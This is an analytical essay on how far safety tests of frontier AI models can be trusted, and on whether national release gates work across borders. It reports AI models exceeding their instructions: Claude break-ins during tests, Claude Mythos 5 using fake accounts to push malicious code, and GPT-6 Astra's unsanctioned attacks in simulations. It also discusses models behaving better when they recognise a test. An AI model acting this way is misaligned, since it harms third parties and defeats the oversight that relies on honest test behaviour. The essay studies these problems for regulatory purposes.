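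In December 2026, tests on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, gave a very high lower bound on AI models' hacking ability. The models began with access to the network but no login, and had to take control of the Windows systems in its research section. AISI had not planted any route for them to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

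The test's conditions affect what a regulator could conclude from it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several that made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and only automated software was defending the network. One of Windows' security features was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked recent patches. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

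The result shows that these models can carry out original attacks on a fairly well-protected network without help, but not that they could defeat a bank with a good security team or that a customer could get the public version to attempt an attack.

Repeated runs make the lower bound firmer. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved the network in all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, its true success rate under those conditions is probably at least 78%, because a model with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

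By the same arithmetic, a model that failed all 12 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 22%. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Now suppose that testers try 3,000 times to get forbidden help from a model and never succeed. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

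(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, a million similar uses would produce about 1,000 failures.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that remain possible in a million similar uses |
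|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. But the testers can't tell, and a popular chatbot handles far more than a million requests. If the testers see one failure in 3,000 trials, the bound rises to about 1,600 in a million.

In practice, the assumptions behind the calculation break down, so the failure rate could be higher than the calculated bound. Test questions often resemble one another. If the 3,000 trials are 30 situations, each worded 100 ways, and the model responds the same way to every wording, the testers have only 30 independent trials. The model could then fail in almost 10% of situations. Testers can also miss failures. If their checks catch only 80% of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 apparently clean trials rises from 1,000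 to 1,250 in a million.

Attackers violate the assumptions most, because they look for requests that work and repeat them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers high-risk, so a test of refusals alone understates the protection. A regulator would need to know how often an attacker gets past all the safeguards before the company notices.

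Tests can easily miss rare failures. The three Claude break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July involved only six of about 141,000 test runs. If every run had carried the same small risk, a test of 3,000 runs would have had an 88% chance of missing the problem. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search that found the break-ins also overlooked some runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

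All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet, so the risk was not spread evenly. Another 100,000 runs with the correct settings could not have led to the same break-ins. For finding failures like these, testing more kinds of situations is more useful than repeating the same one.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

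For biological weapons, officials mostly want to know how much a model helps people who lack training. The largest public laboratory trial of this is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

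Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This was good news, but weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI also got further on most of the individual steps, and more of them kept a cell culture alive (69% against 55%), although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

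A rule that passed any model with "no significant effect" would therefore encourage small trials, which are less likely to detect a real effect. A better rule would require evidence that the effect is below a stated limit. If that limit were a doubling of the success rate, this trial couldn't show that the models passed. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, and few testers could organise that for every new model.

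Written tests are much cheaper than laboratory tests, but their results can differ. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Answering a question correctly is easier than doing the laboratory work, so a regulator that relied only on written tests might hold back models that give little help in a laboratory.

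But the laboratory trial is also out of date. Its participants used models from mid-2025, had four hours of training in using them, and in 40% of cases never showed the AI a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. A skilled user with a late 2026 model might do much better, and nobody can estimate from this trial how much better.

### Do models behave differently in tests?

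The results of behavioural tests depend heavily on the situation. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether it would attack targets outside its assignment in simulated cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The filters that normally block such activity were off, and another AI model simulated the environment, so the attacks harmed nobody.

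OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model, finding Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised task. Its evidence included a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks. Both findings could be true, because a model might become more careful in everyday programming and less careful when asked to win a hacking exercise. In that case, anyone deciding on release from only one of these tests would have misjudged how the model behaves in the other situation.

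A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, which makes it look safer than it is. In AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model took actions beyond its instructions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness that they were being tested.

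A model may fail a test less often because it was trained better or because it recognises that it is being tested. A regulator would need to know which explanation is right, because better training should also reduce failures when customers use the model, but awareness of a test would not. Repeating the test can't show which is right, since a lower failure rate is consistent with both.

Awareness can also make a model look worse. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A model that believes nothing around it is real may take risks that it would avoid in ordinary work. This doesn't excuse the break-ins, since a model can be mistaken about where it is. Because awareness can raise or lower the measured failure rate, testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

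These cases suggest that awareness matters, but they are weaker evidence of how common it is. Testers can reduce the problem by basing tests on real work and comparing the results with behaviour the developer sees in monitored use. Before release, however, they can examine real use only inside the company.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe enough in a particular setting. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and railways. An AI developer might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop anyone from using that ability, or that the model can be trusted with it. The safety case has to state what each claim depends on, so a reviewer can see which test result would undermine the claim.

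A safety case depends on the setting in which the model is deployed. If the case relies on the developer monitoring its own servers, the developer can't use it to justify publishing the weights.

Anthropic made something close to a safety case in 2025, when it argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models within a stated scope. This could save a regulator from reviewing every minor version, as long as someone can tell when a new model falls outside that scope.

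Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more elaborate. Its argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally without Anthropic knowing. If that claim is wrong, the argument is much weaker, because Anthropic rates it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would then prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. The report includes a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is not independent.

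METR examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

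This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, but it did not redact anything. The review still shows how far a safety case can support a decision to release a model. The safety case could justify releasing the models that existed in July, but an argument that depends on limited abilities gets weaker as models become more capable. The developer then needs better evidence about safeguards and behaviour, which was the part METR found least convincing.

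In November, METR reviewed another part of the report, on risks from models that automate AI research, with much greater access to Anthropic's data. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A pass or fail result doesn't convey that a model can be safe enough for now and still be a reason to prepare for the next one.

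### What changes after release

A sound test result can go out of date without any change to the model, because other people build tools that let it work for longer, search more widely or check its own work for mistakes. The limits found in an ability test apply only to the tools the testers had, so a company that tests a model in March may be wrong about what customers can do with it by September.

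Cheaper computing has a similar effect. It lets people make more attempts for the same money, so an ability that looked too unreliable to worry about in a test can become practical. In AISI's test, the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with its successor. If an attack worked only once in 20 attempts, an attacker would spend about $8,600 on average to succeed at the first price and about $3,400 at the second.

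Developers also keep training their models. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's earlier and easier network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the previous version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, a gap this large would arise by chance almost one time in five even if the two versions were equally good. There is stronger evidence of progress in another test, where the newer version solved a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A regulator that had approved the earlier version would have approved a noticeably less capable model.

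Later changes can also make a model less dangerous. Defenders repair the flaws it could exploit, and a developer that hosts the model can strengthen its safeguards. A pass should therefore apply only under the conditions the testers assumed, such as the tools, prices and form of access, and the model should be tested again when any of these changes substantially. Such conditions are much less useful for models with open weights, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

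### Early warning or false assurance?

People who favour testing can argue that an imperfect test can still catch a large jump in ability. Zero Energy completely separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models. The security company Irregular, which tested Astra with OpenAI, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI announced before the launch that its preliminary tests could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber ability, so it knew early enough to strengthen the model's protections.

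These tests gave consistent results, and when ability tests are wrong, they usually underestimate the model. A worrying result is therefore strong evidence even when the test is crude, which is a good reason to let such results delay a release.

There is much less evidence about the value of a good result. Critics worry that a company, a customer or an official will treat a pass as proof of safety and relax other precautions. A pass on China's content test, for instance, is almost no evidence about hacking risks. In the American review, no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, as Mingyan Liu points out in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Liu proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments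 and that the government keep the final decision.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Once a model solves a test network every time, that network can't show whether the next model is slightly or vastly better. AISI's hardest network reached that point sooner than AISI expected, so another perfect score on it would add no new information to a release decision.

Researchers could test the two views against each other by checking how often models that pass later turn out to be dangerous. Before each release, testers would record the highest ability they expect anyone to get from the model within a year, on a stated budget. A year later, a separate team with newer tools would retest the model and review any serious incidents. A model would count as a miss if it had passed but then exceeded the limit or caused serious harm that the tests should have predicted.

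If several out of 20 models were misses, the critics would be right that a pass gives false assurance. If none were, that would favour the supporters, but the 3/*n* rule applies here too. After 20 models without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, and lowering that limit to 5% would take 60 models without a miss. At 20 frontier releases a year, as in the earlier staffing example, that would take three years.

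To check whether tests of behaviour work, a developer could deliberately train flaws into some research copies of a model and give them to outside testers along with normal copies, without saying which are which. Retesting would not settle the question, because a model could hide the same problem twice. If the testers reliably found the flawed copies, including those with kinds of flaws they had not seen before, a clean result on a new model would deserve much more trust. If they often missed them, the decision to release a model would have to rely on limits to its abilities and access, however it behaved in tests.

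## Can a gate hold when models cross borders?

A country that blocks a dangerous model can't stop a foreign company from publishing one that is just as capable. Opponents of national gates argue that if people can simply download the foreign model, the gate holds back the country's own developers and protects nobody. Their argument has three premises:

1. An equally capable foreign or open-weight model exists or soon will.
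2. The country can't keep it out.
3. The time before it arrives is too short to be useful.

The conclusion depends on all three, and it applies only to misuse. If tests show that a company's agent might break into other companies' systems by itself, a similar model abroad is no reason to release it.

### How far behind are open models?

Most recent estimates put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows daily until a better open model comes out. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days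 behind.

Other researchers use different measures. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. *The state of open source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public data from those with private data. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) give estimates for hacking.

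| What the estimate compares | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking, best open model (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months | Barry |
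| Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate the ability of open models, perhaps because developers can train for questions they have seen. It is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability has risen slightly from three months, while the hacking gap was 6–10 months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed.

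AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the institute's hardest one. The US government forced Mythos 5 offline in June because of its hacking abilities. Less than five months later, anyone could download a model that performed about as well on these tests, even though Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from its training data.

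The first premise is therefore false when a leading closed model is first ready, but it usually becomes true within a year. One country's refusal to release a model works more like a delay of several months than a permanent ban.

### The dispute over distillation

The gate itself may affect how soon a foreign model matches an American one, because developers can train a model on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. Yusuf Mahmood, a policy researcher who testified to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, said Chinese developers create fraudulent accounts, send an American model huge numbers of questions and train on the answers. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale".

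Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. Reuters reported in November that an American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

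Suppose a country delays a new model's release by 30 days for testing, and a foreign company would normally match the model four months after its release. If the company mostly copies released models, its version also arrives 30 days later, so the lag stays at four months. If it works independently, the lag falls to about three months. American officials who blame distillation (training on another model's outputs) for China's progress therefore have less reason to fear that a short review would shrink the American lead.

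Restricting access to a model doesn't always prevent others from matching it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but by August the Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete cyberattacks on its own. Zhipu may, however, have learned from other American models that were on the market.

A copy can also be more dangerous than the original. The chairmen of two US House committees warned that distilled models might lack the original's safeguards, according to MeriTalk. A gate could reduce this risk by requiring developers to look for accounts that send a model suspiciously large numbers of queries, but a company that spreads its queries over enough accounts might escape notice.

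### What defenders can do with a few months

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to defenders, is the best test so far of whether a delay is useful. Its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The partners had about four months between the programme's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but CAISI has also reported that the model has strong hacking abilities.

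After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases. With $1,000 of computing, it could produce an attack that let a website read any file on a visitor's computer.

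A head start can therefore backfire if defenders publish thousands of fixes just before attackers get a model that can exploit the flaws those fixes reveal. Software companies would need to use the head start to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it. Four months is plenty of time to update a browser, but it may be too short for a hospital to replace old equipment that no longer gets updates.

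A delay of four to seven months would help less against biological weapons. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more strictly, and health agencies could buy more tests and protective equipment. But even the first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised in Western countries about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The delay would mainly help governments that already had a plan.

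The third premise is thus too pessimistic for most software and closer to the truth for biology.

### How widely Americans use Chinese models

Keeping foreign models out would be difficult partly because many companies already depend on them. Representatives Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China respectively, began investigating the subject in April (Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). In a July letter to DoorDash, they acknowledged that Chinese open models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more customisation (quoted in Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

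Their report of 20 November found that both startups and large companies were adopting these models, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen call this adoption a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

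After the June export ban, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some applications, especially when open-sourced (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). A gate that makes the supply of American models unpredictable could increase the use of foreign models that nobody in the country has tested.

### Five levers over foreign models

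A government can set conditions for any company that sells AI in its market, and fine or exclude companies that break them. This works on developers with customers, offices or money in the country, but does little against a company that gives away its models' weights and has no business there. Weights can also spread against a developer's wishes. In March 2023, Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online about a week after the company began giving researchers access.

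Rules for cloud providers and app stores reach more users, because the largest models need expensive hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights would fill about 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost over $500,000 at 2025 prices. Most people would rent that hardware or use a hosted version, so a government could require cloud companies to refuse models that failed its tests. But a criminal could rent chips abroad. App store rules are even easier to get around. South Korea had new downloads of DeepSeek's app suspended over privacy in February 2025, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked.

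Procurement bans stop government agencies from using a model, and contractors too if the ban covers them. They are quick to introduce and easy to enforce through contracts, and they may persuade cautious companies to avoid the model as well. They don't bind private companies that sell nothing to the government.

Chip controls can slow a foreign developer's next model and make it harder to serve many customers. They can't affect a model that already exists, and smugglers get around them. *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026) reports that a House panel accused China of using sophisticated smuggling networks. Gomes cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That sum would buy roughly 5,000 H100s, which would need about three years to train a model as large as the one in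 the earlier worked example. A single network of that size weakens the controls but doesn't make them useless.

Liability gives a company a financial reason to test a foreign model before building it into a product. The EU's new product liability rules can hold an importer responsible when the manufacturer is outside the EU, but they exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The threat of a lawsuit also won't deter an attacker who has already broken the law.

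All five levers work much better on law-abiding businesses than on criminals. They could keep an untested model out of banks and hospitals, where its mistakes might do great damage, but they can't keep it from a determined hacker. The second premise is therefore mostly true of the people a gate is meant to stop.

Gomes warns that restrictions lead people to hide their use of AI. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. He thinks governments could keep more users in monitored settings by combining restrictions with subsidised access to approved cloud services. This would be a sensible addition to a gate, though it wouldn't attract people trying to avoid monitoring.

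### Would Britain lose access to foreign models?

A country that depends on foreign models may find that an effective gate keeps out models it needs. On 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models before commercial release. She compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and wanted the access to cover open-weight models too, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

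The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports him saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away. Reynolds told the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if there were a new regulator.

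The British government prefers an international agreement. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to propose a Manchester Compact on AI safety, with technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before the talks finish.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee had made the case for legislation in November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs point out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, reports of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. They want the law to provide powers to examine a model and halt its deployment, among other changes. They acknowledge that most leading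 developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

Britain can lose access to advanced American models even if it passes no law of its own. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House blocked British officials from testing these models, then reversed the decision. The June export ban also cut off foreign customers regardless of their own countries' rules.

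But Reynolds's fear is reasonable. In 2024 Meta refused to license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model to people and companies based in the EU, citing uncertainty about European regulation. Britain's economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's, so a developer would give up less by staying away. The risk depends on what the law requires, and a long approval process would give companies a reason to launch in Britain last. Requiring them to send AISI the safety report they already prepare for the EU's AI Office would add very little work, and would at least give British officials the evidence.

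### When could one country accept another's tests?

Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's test results or approvals, so a developer doesn't have to repeat the work in each one. Accepting only the results requires less trust than accepting approvals, because each country still makes its own decision. For example, the EU and the United States accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but each still approves medicines itself. They first agreed to this in 1998 but had to revise the arrangement in 2017, and American officials finished assessing the EU's national inspectorates only in 2019.

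For AI, several things would have to match:

- The model, including its version, safeguards and form of access. A test of a chatbot's filters is no help to a country deciding about downloadable weights.
- The danger. Britain could not use China's content test to judge a model's hacking skills.
- The method, including the tools, budget and number of attempts. Joint exercises have already shown that small differences can change the result.
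- The testers' competence and independence, which an accreditation body could check.
- The information that countries share. The classified American cyber benchmark would be hard to share beyond close allies.

Countries need the same pass criterion only if they accept each other's approvals. Britain could use an American measurement of a model's hacking ability and apply its own stricter limit.

Countries in an AI agreement would also need to warn each other about problems found later and be free to stop relying on each other's test results. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the American regulator that had certified it. The EU's regulator then reviewed the design itself before letting the aircraft fly again.

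### What world trade law allows

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade allows governments to require tests for legitimate aims, including national security and human health. Under Article 2, product rules must not treat imports worse than similar domestic products or restrict trade more than necessary. Article 5 applies similar limits to testing procedures. Governments should generally use relevant international standards, and give other countries notice and time to comment unless the matter is urgent. Under Article 6, governments must accept foreign test results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure is as reliable as their own.

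A gate that tested only Chinese models would be vulnerable to a challenge at the WTO. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American law that banned clove cigarettes, most of which came from Indonesia, but allowed menthol ones, most of which were made in the United States. A government could more easily defend a gate that tested every model above the same level of hacking ability, wherever the developer was based.

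The agreement's preamble says that no country should be prevented from protecting its essential security interests, and Article 10 lets governments keep sensitive information secret. But under Article 2, a security rule must restrict trade no more than necessary. The WTO's main treaty on goods has a broader security exception, and lawyers disagree about whether it also excuses breaches of this agreement. In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could review a government's use of the broader exception, though it accepted Russia's use in that case.

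The agreement may not cover most frontier models, because it applies to goods. A robot with a built-in model is a good, but a chatbot on a foreign server is more like a service, which falls under a separate treaty with its own security exception. WTO members have never settled how to classify downloaded software. The agreement also excludes government procurement. Enforcement is weak, because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since 2019. Governments therefore have little reason to forgo a test because of trade law, though it still gives them good reason to make the test fair and explain it well.

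### Have EU rules changed what companies do elsewhere?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies' habit of following EU rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two. Apple changed the iPhone's charging port everywhere after the EU required a common charger. But software is easier to vary by country than hardware, and when another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores, the company at first did so only in the EU.

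A frontier model has some features of both, because its tests and safeguards will probably be the same everywhere, while reports and special access for officials can stay in Europe.

Major American developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, and laws in California and South Korea resemble parts of the EU's approach. It is hard to show that the EU caused much of this. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and many companies promised similar frameworks in Seoul. The Code seems mostly to have made existing practices more detailed and harder to abandon.

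Before the EU's enforcement powers began in August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos, according to The Next Web. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that Europe had learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "from a corporate blog".

If a company changed a model's safeguards worldwide after the AI Office objected to them, that would be stronger evidence of influence. No such case was publicly known by early December, but the Office had held its powers for only four months. The first such case could come from its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about security during testing, because neither company is likely to run a safer test environment only for models it sells in Europe.
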